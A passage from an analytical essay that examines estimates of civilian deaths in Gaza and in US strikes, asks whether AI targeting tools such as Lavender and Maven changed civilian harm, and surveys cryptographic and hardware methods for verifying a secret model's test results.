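The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. This may be untrue in Gaza. A family that knows a hospital has recorded a death has less reason to report it online, which would shrink the overlap. With 20 shared names instead of 30, the formula gives 150 deaths. But a well-connected family may both reach a hospital and post an obituary, which would increase the overlap. With 40 shared names, the formula gives 75.

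Matching errors also affect the estimate. If researchers miss three of the 30 matches because of different spellings, the estimate rises to 111. The method also cannot properly account for people who had no chance of being on any list, such as a family buried together with nobody left to report them.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists: the ministry's hospital records, its online survey and social media obituaries. The lead researcher told AFP that they kept only deaths that relatives, morgues or hospitals had confirmed (Al-Monitor, 2025). With three lists, researchers can allow for some dependence between pairs of lists. The team fitted several models with different assumptions about dependence and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95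 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths for that period, according to LSHTM, the London university where the researchers worked. That is 41 per cent below the estimate, so the estimate is 70 per cent higher than the ministry's figure. Some headlines wrongly put it at about 40 per cent higher.

The raw overlap also suggests a large undercount. The ministry's lists included 1,721 (54 per cent) of the 3,190 people in the obituaries. Airwars found 75 per cent in a similar comparison for the first three weeks of the war. One would expect such a fall as hospitals stopped working, although the two teams may also have collected different kinds of obituary.

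Spagat told the NZ Herald that the study had convinced him the real toll was higher than the official one, but he called the result "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested. He and his colleagues later pointed out that two of the three lists came from the ministry, and that the intervals from different plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of that range is well above the official count of 37,877, so the evidence for an undercount is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. Jamaluddine and Checchi (2024) published the data and code, so critics can test other models.

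### A survey of 2,000 households

A household survey can estimate a death toll without a list of the dead. Interviewers ask a sample of families who has died, and researchers scale the answers up to the whole population. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaza Mortality Survey, which a Palestinian research centre carried out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025.

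The interviewers could work only in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, in the south and centre of Gaza. To represent the north, Gaza City and Rafah, they interviewed people who had fled those places and were living in tents and shelters. The researchers chose 200 small areas and ten households in each. Of the 2,058 households approached, 58 refused. One adult per household first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder to add a dead relative from another household.

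The 2,000 households had 9,729 original members, of whom 393 had died violently. If each member represents the same number of Gaza's residents, about 217, that gives 85,200 violent deaths. But the sample contained too many men and too many small households. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure of 49,090 was about 35 per cent lower. The researchers also estimated 8,540 more non-violent deaths than expected in peacetime.

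The interval is wide for a sample of nearly 10,000 people. If the 393 deaths had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 7,400 either way instead of 11,600. It is larger partly because a single bomb can kill several members of a household and their neighbours, so a survey of 2,000 households provides less information than its size suggests.

Several gaps probably made the estimate too low. The interviewers could not find households in which everyone had died, or reach the 20 to 22 per cent of the population who still lived in the north, Gaza City and Rafah. Higher death rates there could raise the total by 7 to 27 per cent. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

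Critics believe the survey's estimate was too high. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University, and Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst, reanalysed the data in a letter to *The Lancet Global Health*. *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman, 2026) summarises the letter, and Zlochin also set out their case in *The Jewish Chronicle*. One team did about 8 per cent of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. In one place it reported deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. A second team also recorded unusually many deaths, and the households it visited averaged 2.8 people, compared with 5.5 in Gaza as a whole. Location data suggest that interviewers often stayed near main roads instead of covering their whole areas.

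Spagat and colleagues had investigated the first team and found that three of its areas were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, that five were in heavily attacked places, and that its results were similar whether or not a supervisor was present. Without that team, the estimate falls to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), still above the official count. Zlochin calculates that leaving out both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to roughly 60,000 or less, and puts the ministry's figure within the margin of error.

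Removing the teams that found the most deaths would lower the estimate even if every interviewer had worked perfectly. The odd household sizes are a better reason for suspicion because they do not depend on the number of deaths. They could also be a sign of double counting, a possibility the critics raised, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. If a family had split between two tents, each half might list only its own members and the same dead father. Spagat and colleagues treat the small average household as evidence that people did not add outside relatives, but it does not rule out this kind of double counting.

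The medical charity MSF (2025) did a smaller survey of 2,523 people in the households of its Palestinian staff. Spagat and colleagues cite an earlier account of it that gave a death rate of just over 2 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in their own unadjusted sample. Aid workers' families aren't typical of Gaza, so the lower rate does not refute the larger survey. MSF also matched the deaths it recorded to the ministry's list by identity number, name and birth date. The same check in the larger survey would have helped to expose any double counting.

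Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues estimate 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024, and describe their result and the survey's as validating each other. But they scaled up the official toll using reporting rates from the capture–recapture study, so the agreement provides less independent support than that description suggests. The estimates rest on two separate methods, the survey and capture–recapture, and both point to an undercount of roughly a third or more. That proportion does not necessarily apply to today's toll, because the ministry may have added many of the missing deaths since January 2025.

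### What age and sex can show

If every fighter was a man aged 18 to 64, the number of fighters killed cannot exceed the number of such men killed. The survey estimate is 32,900 such men, or 43.8 per cent of violent deaths. On that assumption, at least 56.2 per cent of those killed were civilians. The minimum is 54 per cent in the ministry's records and 59 per cent in the lists in the capture–recapture study. These shares are more certain than the totals, because they change little when the total does.

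This limit is enough to test some official claims. In 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that about one civilian had died for every fighter. If so, 37,600 of the 75,200 dead would have to be fighters, including all 32,900 men and 4,700 women, children or older people.

The limit is not absolute, because some fighters were probably 16 or 17, and some may have been women or over 64. Fighters who died in tunnels may also be absent from the lists and the survey. If all the missing people were dead, the share of women, children and older people would fall to 52.2 per cent.

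The larger problem is that most men in Gaza were not fighters, so the real number of fighters killed could be far below the limit. If civilian men died about as often as women, the survey's 32,900 dead men and 16,600 dead women aged 18 to 64 would imply about 16,300 dead fighters, or 22 per cent of all violent deaths. But civilian men may have taken more risks, for example by going out for food or digging for survivors. The survey recorded 31 violent deaths among boys aged 12 to 17 and only 11 among girls of that age. Few of those boys are likely to have been fighters, so a surplus of male deaths is poor evidence that the additional dead were fighters.

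The age and sex of the dead are better evidence of how the killing changed. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues used records of Palestinian conflict deaths between 2000 and 2022, in which 92 per cent of the dead were male and 56 per cent were men aged 20 to 40. On the ministry's first list from October 2023, about 40 per cent were female and 24 per cent were men aged 20 to 40. Bombing family homes would produce such a change whether or not the army had correctly identified the man it wanted to kill.

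### The leaked intelligence database

Israeli military intelligence keeps its own record of dead fighters. Reporters obtained figures from it dated May 2025 and published them in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*. The database listed 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It recorded 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as "probably dead", a total of 8,900. Between 100 and 300 of these were senior Hamas operatives, and the vast majority were junior.

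The ministry's toll at that time was about 53,000. The civilian share follows from two divisions:

- Counting certain and probable deaths, 8,900 ÷ 53,000 = 16.8 per cent were fighters, so 83.2 per cent were civilians.
- Counting only certain deaths, 7,330 ÷ 53,000 = 13.8 per cent were fighters, so 86.2 per cent were civilians.

The weakest step in both calculations is treating everyone outside the database's list of dead fighters as a civilian. Intelligence sources told +972 that the database omitted fighters whom the military had killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the army also skipped damage assessments for junior militants, as officers said, it may never have recorded many of their deaths, and the headline's "at least 83%" is too strong.

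Other errors would make the civilian share too low. Middle East Eye's *Israeli military’s own data* (2025) notes that intelligence officers may have listed police officers or administrators as fighters. The death toll was probably also an undercount. If the ministry was still recording only 65.3 per cent of violent deaths, as the survey implies for January 2025, the true total in May was about 81,000. The table shows how the civilian share changes under different assumptions.

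| Fighters killed | Civilian share of 53,000 deaths | Civilian share of 81,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain deaths only) | 86 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 8,900 (certain and probable) | 83 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 13,900 (adding 5,000 unnamed fighters) | 74 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 20,000 (the military's public figure) | 62 per cent | 75 per cent |

The figure of 5,000 unnamed fighters is only an illustration. In the last column, all uncounted deaths beyond the stated number of fighters are also assumed to be civilian. If fighters were as common among the uncounted dead as among the counted, the civilian share would stay at 83 per cent however large the undercount was.

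+972 first asked the military about the figures in late July 2025. The military did not dispute them and described counting dead fighters as "a complex intelligence process" that draws on many sources. Three weeks later the *Guardian* asked about the same data, and the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its response. It now called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not say which figures were wrong, give the right ones or explain why its answer had changed. It did confirm that the database exists, so the dispute is about its contents.

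### Official fighter counts

The military's public counts rose and fell during the war. The figures in this table come from +972's investigation, except the last, which comes from the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* (2026).

| Date | Fighters reported killed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 10,000 | A senior security official, by implication |
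| December 2023 | 7,860 | A military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | The military |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | The military |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | The military |
| November 2024 | "Close to 20,000" | Netanyahu |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | The outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi |
| Shortly before the October 2025 ceasefire | At least 22,000 | The military |

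A running total of deaths cannot fall unless somebody changes the method or corrects a mistake. The drop to 14,000 may reflect a stricter standard of proof, as the words "with high probability" suggest. Intelligence sources traced some of the high figures to an older database at the army's Southern Command that held no names. A security official confirmed that early counts relied on commanders' statements, such as "I killed five terrorists". One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, but one of its officers said all but two had been unarmed.

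DW reported that the conflict monitor ACLED had found detailed military reports for only about 8,500 dead militants by October 2024. That is close to the 8,900 in the database seven months later, but both figures ultimately come from the Israeli military.

Supporters of a higher count of dead fighters use a different kind of evidence. *Hamas's Own Goal in the Battle for Perception*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, starts with 19,306 grants to widows, which it takes to represent dead Hamas operatives. It adds thousands for other groups and for widows still seeking the grant, and reaches a total of about 30,000 dead fighters. The Algemeiner's *How Social Media Got Hamas Casualty Figures Wrong* (2026) puts the number at 25,000. It rejects a claim of 50,000 because that many deaths would have left Hamas with virtually no fighters.

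The grants are useful evidence because they do not depend on Israeli commanders' reports. But INSS's total relies on every grant having gone to a fighter's widow, and it includes thousands of deaths that INSS assumed. INSS compares its figure of 30,000 dead fighters with a total toll of 72,037. If 46 per cent of the dead were men aged 18 to 64, as in the ministry's earlier records, nine in ten of those men must have been fighters for INSS's figure to be right. Halevi's figure of 20,000 requires almost the same proportion with the ministry's toll for January 2025, but only about six in ten with the survey's larger total. The higher fighter counts are therefore more plausible if the ministry undercounted the dead than if it exaggerated.

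Probably more than 8,900 fighters had been killed by mid-2025, but the published evidence does not establish how many more. Even if 20,000 had been killed, the official toll would imply about three civilian deaths for every two fighters, and the larger estimate about three for every one. The proportion also changed over time. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports ACLED data implying that about 94 per cent of those killed in the offensive that began in March 2025 were civilians.

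### A bad list or a permissive rule

A high civilian share of the dead could mean that the army's target list was full of civilians, or that the list was accurate and commanders allowed many bystanders to die with each target. The table gives combinations of list accuracy and bystander deaths that would each produce the database's 83 per cent, if every strike killed its intended target.

| Share of targets who really were fighters | Average bystanders killed per strike |
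|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 5.0 |
| 90 per cent | 4.4 |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.2 |

A target list with no errors and five bystanders killed per strike would produce the same share of civilians among the dead as a list that is wrong half the time and two bystanders killed per strike. The reported limits on civilian deaths, up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander, would have allowed either average. The overall share therefore neither supports nor contradicts the staff check that found Lavender 90 per cent accurate.

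The age and sex of the dead don't help establish whether a target was correctly identified. When a bomb kills a correctly identified militant at home with his wife and three children, the dead are one man, one woman and three children, just as they would be if he were a civilian whom software had confused with somebody else.

Many deaths also had little to do with a target list. Ground troops shot people, as in Rafah, and Gaza health officials said that by August 2025 close to 2,000 Palestinians had died while waiting for aid. Including those deaths in a test of Lavender would attribute to it the results of decisions made without it.

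To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know, for each strike, whom the army meant to kill, whether Lavender had suggested him, how many bystanders the commander had agreed to risk, and who died. They could then sort the dead into fighters, people mistaken for fighters, and bystanders. Lawyers need similar detail because the law judges each attack separately, not by a ratio for the whole war (Lieber Institute, *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t*, 2026).

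The Israeli military may already hold much of this information. Sources told +972 that the 47,653 names came from internal Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents. If that is true, the military could check how many of the people Lavender flagged appear in those documents, and how many of the targets that analysts found without it do. The documents would be an imperfect record of membership, because some members may have left and American intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited about 15,000 more during the war. Lavender's developers would also have to show that they had not trained it on the same names. Even so, the comparison would be informative, and the military could publish the totals without naming anyone.

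## Civilian deaths per strike, official and independent

A death toll rises with the number of attacks, so a military that bombs more often may kill more civilians even while its targeting improves. To allow for this, researchers divide by the number of strikes. They use two versions of the measure:

- civilian deaths per strike = civilian deaths ÷ strikes
- share of harmful strikes = strikes that killed or injured civilians ÷ strikes

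Official and independent figures for civilian deaths per strike can differ widely. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen in 2025. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepts that 153 civilians were killed in three incidents, while Airwars counts at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. Airwars' count of deaths is about one and a half times the Pentagon's, and its count of incidents is ten times as high.

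The number of civilian deaths and the number of strikes are both open to dispute. The death count depends on which allegations assessors believe and whom they count as civilians. What counts as one strike can also range widely in size. The US-led coalition against Islamic State counted a single strike whether one aircraft dropped one bomb on a vehicle or several aircraft dropped dozens of bombs on a group of buildings. Official lists also omit some attacks. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks there.

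### Drone strikes under Obama

In July 2016 the Obama administration published its first tally of deaths from drone and other counter-terrorism strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, with 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, had tracked the same campaigns through press reports, leaked documents, court papers and field visits. It had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths, according to Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). Dividing both death counts by the official 473 strikes gives 0.14 to 0.25 civilian deaths per strike using the government's figures and 0.80 to 1.69 using the Bureau's.

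The Washington Times (2016) reported that the administration attributed the gap partly to differing definitions of a combatant. The totals for all deaths seem to support this, because the two minimums were close, at 2,436 in the official count and 2,753 in the Bureau's. But the Bureau's minimum was 317 higher for all deaths and 316 higher for civilians, so the government could also have missed several hundred deaths entirely. The government published only totals, not the strike-by-strike list that would have shown which explanation was right.

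For 2016, the government reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, while the Bureau recorded 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths, according to Airwars' archive of the Bureau's work. The counts differ by only three to five deaths, but the official rate is one death per 53 strikes and the Bureau's is one per 8 to 12 strikes, approximately. President Trump ended the government's yearly tally in 2019.

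### A ground survey in Iraq

For *The Uncounted*, a *New York Times Magazine* investigation published in November 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal went to three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had recently lost and looked for every air strike there, whether or not anyone had alleged civilian deaths. They found 103 strikes, about one in five of which had killed civilians. The coalition's own data implied one in 157 for Iraq as a whole, a rate 31 times lower.

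At the coalition's rate, we would expect fewer than one of the 103 strikes to have killed a civilian. Khan and Gopal found about 20 that did, so chance can't explain the gap. The choice of places explains some of the gap, since all three were built-up and many coalition strikes hit open country. But even if only a tenth of all strikes hit places like these and the rest killed no civilians, one strike in 50 would have killed civilians, about three times the official rate.

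### Two deaths in Somalia, or at least 71

By early 2020, US Africa Command had accepted that its attacks in Somalia killed two civilians in more than a decade, the woman and child who died near El Buur. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilian deaths in 31 incidents since 2007. By the official figures, one of the 204 attacks the US had acknowledged harmed civilians, or 0.5 per cent. By Airwars' figures, 31 of 280 acknowledged and alleged attacks did, or 11 per cent. Both attack totals include some ground raids.

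Africa Command had reasons to doubt outside claims. It said that al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced residents into false reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). It also said that it used intelligence methods that outsiders lack. But researchers who reviewed its procedures found that it had evaluated 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. The command told The Intercept that it could not reach al-Shabaab strongholds. That is a fair explanation for not visiting them, but it is also a reason to expect that the command missed some deaths.

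By December 2025 the US had acknowledged five civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars put the number at 91 to 167. Nobody can calculate an official rate for 2026 because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. In November 2026, Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny relays the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from the first two.

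| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are due to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

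Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. He points out that Trump had loosened the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived, that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve them, and that the military used private contractors more. He concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir responded that the technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the reported reply includes no figures.

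The comparison also seems to include poorly supported allegations. Its two periods total at least 104 civilian deaths. Yet in December 2025, Airwars put the minimum for the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 deaths when it counted only incidents graded "confirmed" or "fair". Unless Airwars has since upgraded many cases, some of the 104 deaths must come from incidents with weaker grades.

### How few events it takes

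When harmful strikes are rare, a handful of them can create or remove a trend. The invented example below has 60 strikes before a new system arrives and 150 after. In every row, 30 of the later strikes harm civilians.

| Harmful strikes before | Rate before | Rate after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 60 | 15 per cent | 20 per cent | Harm rose by a third |
| 12 of 60 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | No change |
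| 15 of 60 | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | Harm fell by a fifth |

If the true risk were 20 per cent throughout, the first period would still have about a one-in-five chance of nine or fewer harmful strikes, and about the same chance of 15 or more.

The real figures are similar to those in the first row. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Four more harmful strikes in the earlier period would have made the two rates equal.

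Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one attack can kill many people. Airwars' *Somali Military Forces* lists at least 21 reported deaths near Jamaame in southern Somalia in November 2025, in an incident where sources disagreed about who was responsible. One more event of that size in the earlier period would have raised that period's rate from 0.39 to 0.71 deaths per strike, well above the later rate.

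### What else changed

Besides chance, confounding could also explain the rise. Confounding occurs when something else that affects harm changes at about the same time as the thing under study.

The change in the rules for strikes is the most obvious confounder. Until March 2017, US forces in Somalia needed near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Trump then reportedly removed that requirement in parts of the country by designating them "areas of active hostilities". Donald Bolduc, then commander of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that the command carried out strikes it would previously have ruled out. The pace of strikes had also begun to rise before Maven could have had much effect. The Pentagon reported 14 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017, according to The Nation's *Inside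 the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. A senior adviser told the magazine that Somalia's new president, elected in February 2017, had given the Pentagon a "blank check" over where and when to strike.

About 15 of the 24 months before Maven therefore fell under the old rules, while all of the later period fell under the new ones. Excluding the months under the old rules would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

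A change in rules can even hide an improvement. In this invented example, AI makes strikes safer under both sets of rules, but the military makes far more of its strikes under the loose ones:

| | Strict rules | Loose rules | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strikes before AI | 5 of 50 (10 per cent) | 3 of 10 (30 per cent) | 8 of 60 (13 per cent) |
| Harmful strikes with AI | 2 of 40 (5 per cent) | 30 of 120 (25 per cent) | 32 of 160 (20 per cent) |

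Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that AI had made strikes more dangerous. If a military tightens its rules while introducing AI, the same calculation can also hide harm caused by AI.

Better reporting could also have raised the later figures. Amnesty International interviewed 142 people for its March 2019 report and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Those strikes took place between April 2017 and December 2018, mostly in the later period, so including them adds mainly to the later count. (Amnesty did not pick the five at random, so their average of 2.8 deaths per strike can't be applied to the whole campaign.) Africa Command's first regular report on civilian harm covered only the period after 1 February 2019, according to Horn Observer's *US military sheds some light on civilian casualties from shadowy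 war*. However, the Bureau had been collecting reports on Somalia for years before Maven, so there are some records for the earlier period. But the rise would disappear if researchers had missed just 4 of 13 harmful strikes in the first period.

Some of the strikes may not be American. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, almost exactly the period before Maven. The analysis classed only 14 of them as "US supported". *Appendix A* (2023), a list compiled from Airwars' data to accompany a law article, has 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda. Africa Command claimed 245 of them, and the other 84 could be undeclared strikes, CIA strikes or another country's strikes.

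Wrong attributions distort a comparison over time more if they become more common. *An alleged Turkish strike in Somalia emphasizes the challenge of tracking strikes* (Sterman, 2024) shows how this can happen. Airwars' count of possible US strikes rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023, while acknowledged strikes rose only from 13 to 15. Airwars based many of the unacknowledged entries on Somali officials' references to "international partners", which could have meant Turkey. Its director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria help to capture underreported incidents, which the group can then raise with the military. That is a good reason to keep such strikes in an archive, but it doesn't justify including them when measuring a trend.

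This problem looks smaller for the Maven comparison. Officials reported 49 strikes for 2016 and 2017 combined and 110 for 2018 and 2019, so they did not acknowledge roughly a quarter of Airwars' strikes in each period. The number of strikes also more than doubled in the official figures.

Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software, so its arrival at the base did not mean that they used it. To account for the whole rise, about three-quarters of the strikes that used Maven would have had to harm civilians if it aided only a tenth of the later strikes, but only one in five if it aided all of them. Three-quarters is hard to believe and one in five is not, so the case against Maven depends heavily on how many strikes it aided, which the US still classifies.

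### No sign of a benefit is not proof of harm

The Somali figures support Shabibi's statement that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm there, but not the stronger claim that AI made strikes more dangerous, which readers could easily take from his headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures are consistent with Maven having prevented some deaths, made no difference or caused many.

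Even the weaker statement is weak evidence against Maven, because this comparison would probably have missed a real benefit. If AI cut the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 strikes with it and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. By December 2025, the US had declared only 302 attacks in Somalia in almost 19 years. But Maven's supporters claim a benefit, so the lack of data is a bigger problem for them than for Shabibi.

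Looser rules from the White House would have contributed to the increase in strikes even without any software. But Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may also have caused some of the additional strikes, as Shabibi suggests. If it did, a per-strike rate would leave out part of Maven's effect on total deaths.

### Records that would settle it

The military would have to label every strike by whether AI helped to find, identify or prioritise the target, and whether anyone acted on its output. It would also need comparable strikes without AI, carried out under the same rules, in similar terrain and with similar weapons. They would have to be planned in the same way too, because a strike that troops call in under fire differs from one that follows weeks of surveillance. Iraq and Syria would not work as a comparison for Somalia, because Maven reached all three in the same month.

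The best method would be to assign the software at random. During Maven's first years, commanders could have switched it on for a random half of their drone missions and left analysts to watch the rest as before. Differences in rules, weather and reporting would then have tended to even out between the two groups. People assessing civilian harm should examine every strike, not just those that drew complaints, without knowing which group it belonged to.

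Investigators would learn more from each case if they also recorded how the harm happened. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to define the mechanisms behind them. In one case, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Better object recognition might prevent some mistakes like this, but it would do little where a commander knew that civilians were present and struck anyway. If Maven works as its supporters say, deaths from mistaken identity should fall before other civilian deaths do.

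The US military already holds much of this information, but comparing strikes made with and without AI is getting harder. In Iran, Maven supported almost every strike. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes an independent audit after grave civilian harm, but that would cover only the worst cases. Africa Command could begin by labelling which of its 104 strikes in 2026 used AI. That is too few strikes to detect a modest effect, so it would have to pool them with other commands' strikes, using the same definitions of a strike, a civilian and the use of AI.

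## Ways to verify a secret system without publishing it

One good reason for militaries to withhold accuracy results is that an enemy could use the details. But a military can prove a result without publishing the data behind it. Cryptographers have worked out how to do this for test scores, and inspectors with security clearances could do something similar for strikes.

### Proving a test score

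The method that South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed starts with a hash, the same kind of short code that investigators use to show that nobody has altered a video. Changing a single number in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different model with the same hash. A vendor that wanted to prove how well its secret software recognises tanks would follow these steps:

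1. The vendor publishes the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This commits the vendor to one model.
2. A tester picks the images and their correct labels, and publishes a hash of them if they have to stay secret.
3. The vendor runs the model on every image in the ordinary way and keeps the outputs.
4. For each image, the vendor's computer produces a proof that the committed weights gave that output.
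5. A final proof checks all the others, compares the outputs with the labels, and reveals only the score.
6. Anyone can check the final proof without seeing the weights. Users can later pick an output from the field and demand proof that it came from the same model.

The order matters, because a vendor that saw the images before committing could train the model on them.

The proofs in steps 4 and 5 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They turn the model's calculation into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker picks from about 2^124 possible points, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. Random numbers mixed into the answers keep the checker from working out the weights.

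Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. South and colleagues could prove one output of a tiny image classifier in 3.1 seconds, so a test of 1,000 images would have taken about 52 minutes. But proving a single token (a word or part of one) from a language model with just 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system that its developers tested on a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this is still 72 to 94 times the computation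 needed to run the model normally. It is practical for a test, though, because a thousand questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take less than three hours.

Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that FlashProve checks only one token of a reply by default. That is enough for a yes-or-no question about a vehicle, but not for an intelligence summary. Solberg's system, also called Sable, checks whole replies from a model with 32 billion parameters, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

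Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. A military would therefore have to use the converted model in the field, because the proof would not apply to the original.

The proofs may also reveal what kind of model it is. South and colleagues concede this about their system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers often treat a model's architecture as highly sensitive. Spot checks are faster but reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation by a seven-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof takes 388 seconds. The checker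 then examines one path through the network and learns the weights along it.

### Running the test on secure hardware

Another option is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or changing the memory inside it. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a built-in secret key, so a remote user can check what is running.

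In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such hardware to hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. Both sides first check the chip's signature. Each then sends encrypted files that only the protected environment can decrypt. The environment runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A zero-knowledge proof like the one South and colleagues describe cannot hide the test from the developer, because whoever computes the proof needs the test images.

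Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was about 100 times slower than a graphics chip because it ran on ordinary processors. Newer hardware has nearly removed that slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured machines. They work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

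Resistance to physical attack matters more for a military than for most users, because a military that tests its own software on its own computer can open the case. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards hardware that runs fast but gives up this resistance. That may be acceptable when a cloud company guards the machine and has no interest in the result. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, in an attack they called TEE.fail.

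The two sides could guard the machine together, or repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest the second approach, which would let a sceptic choose which manufacturer to trust, but they acknowledge that one compromised chip would be enough to leak the model and the test.

### The warhead precedent

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to know that a warhead is real without learning its design. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that past treaties focused on missiles and bombers because there was no reliable way to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads.

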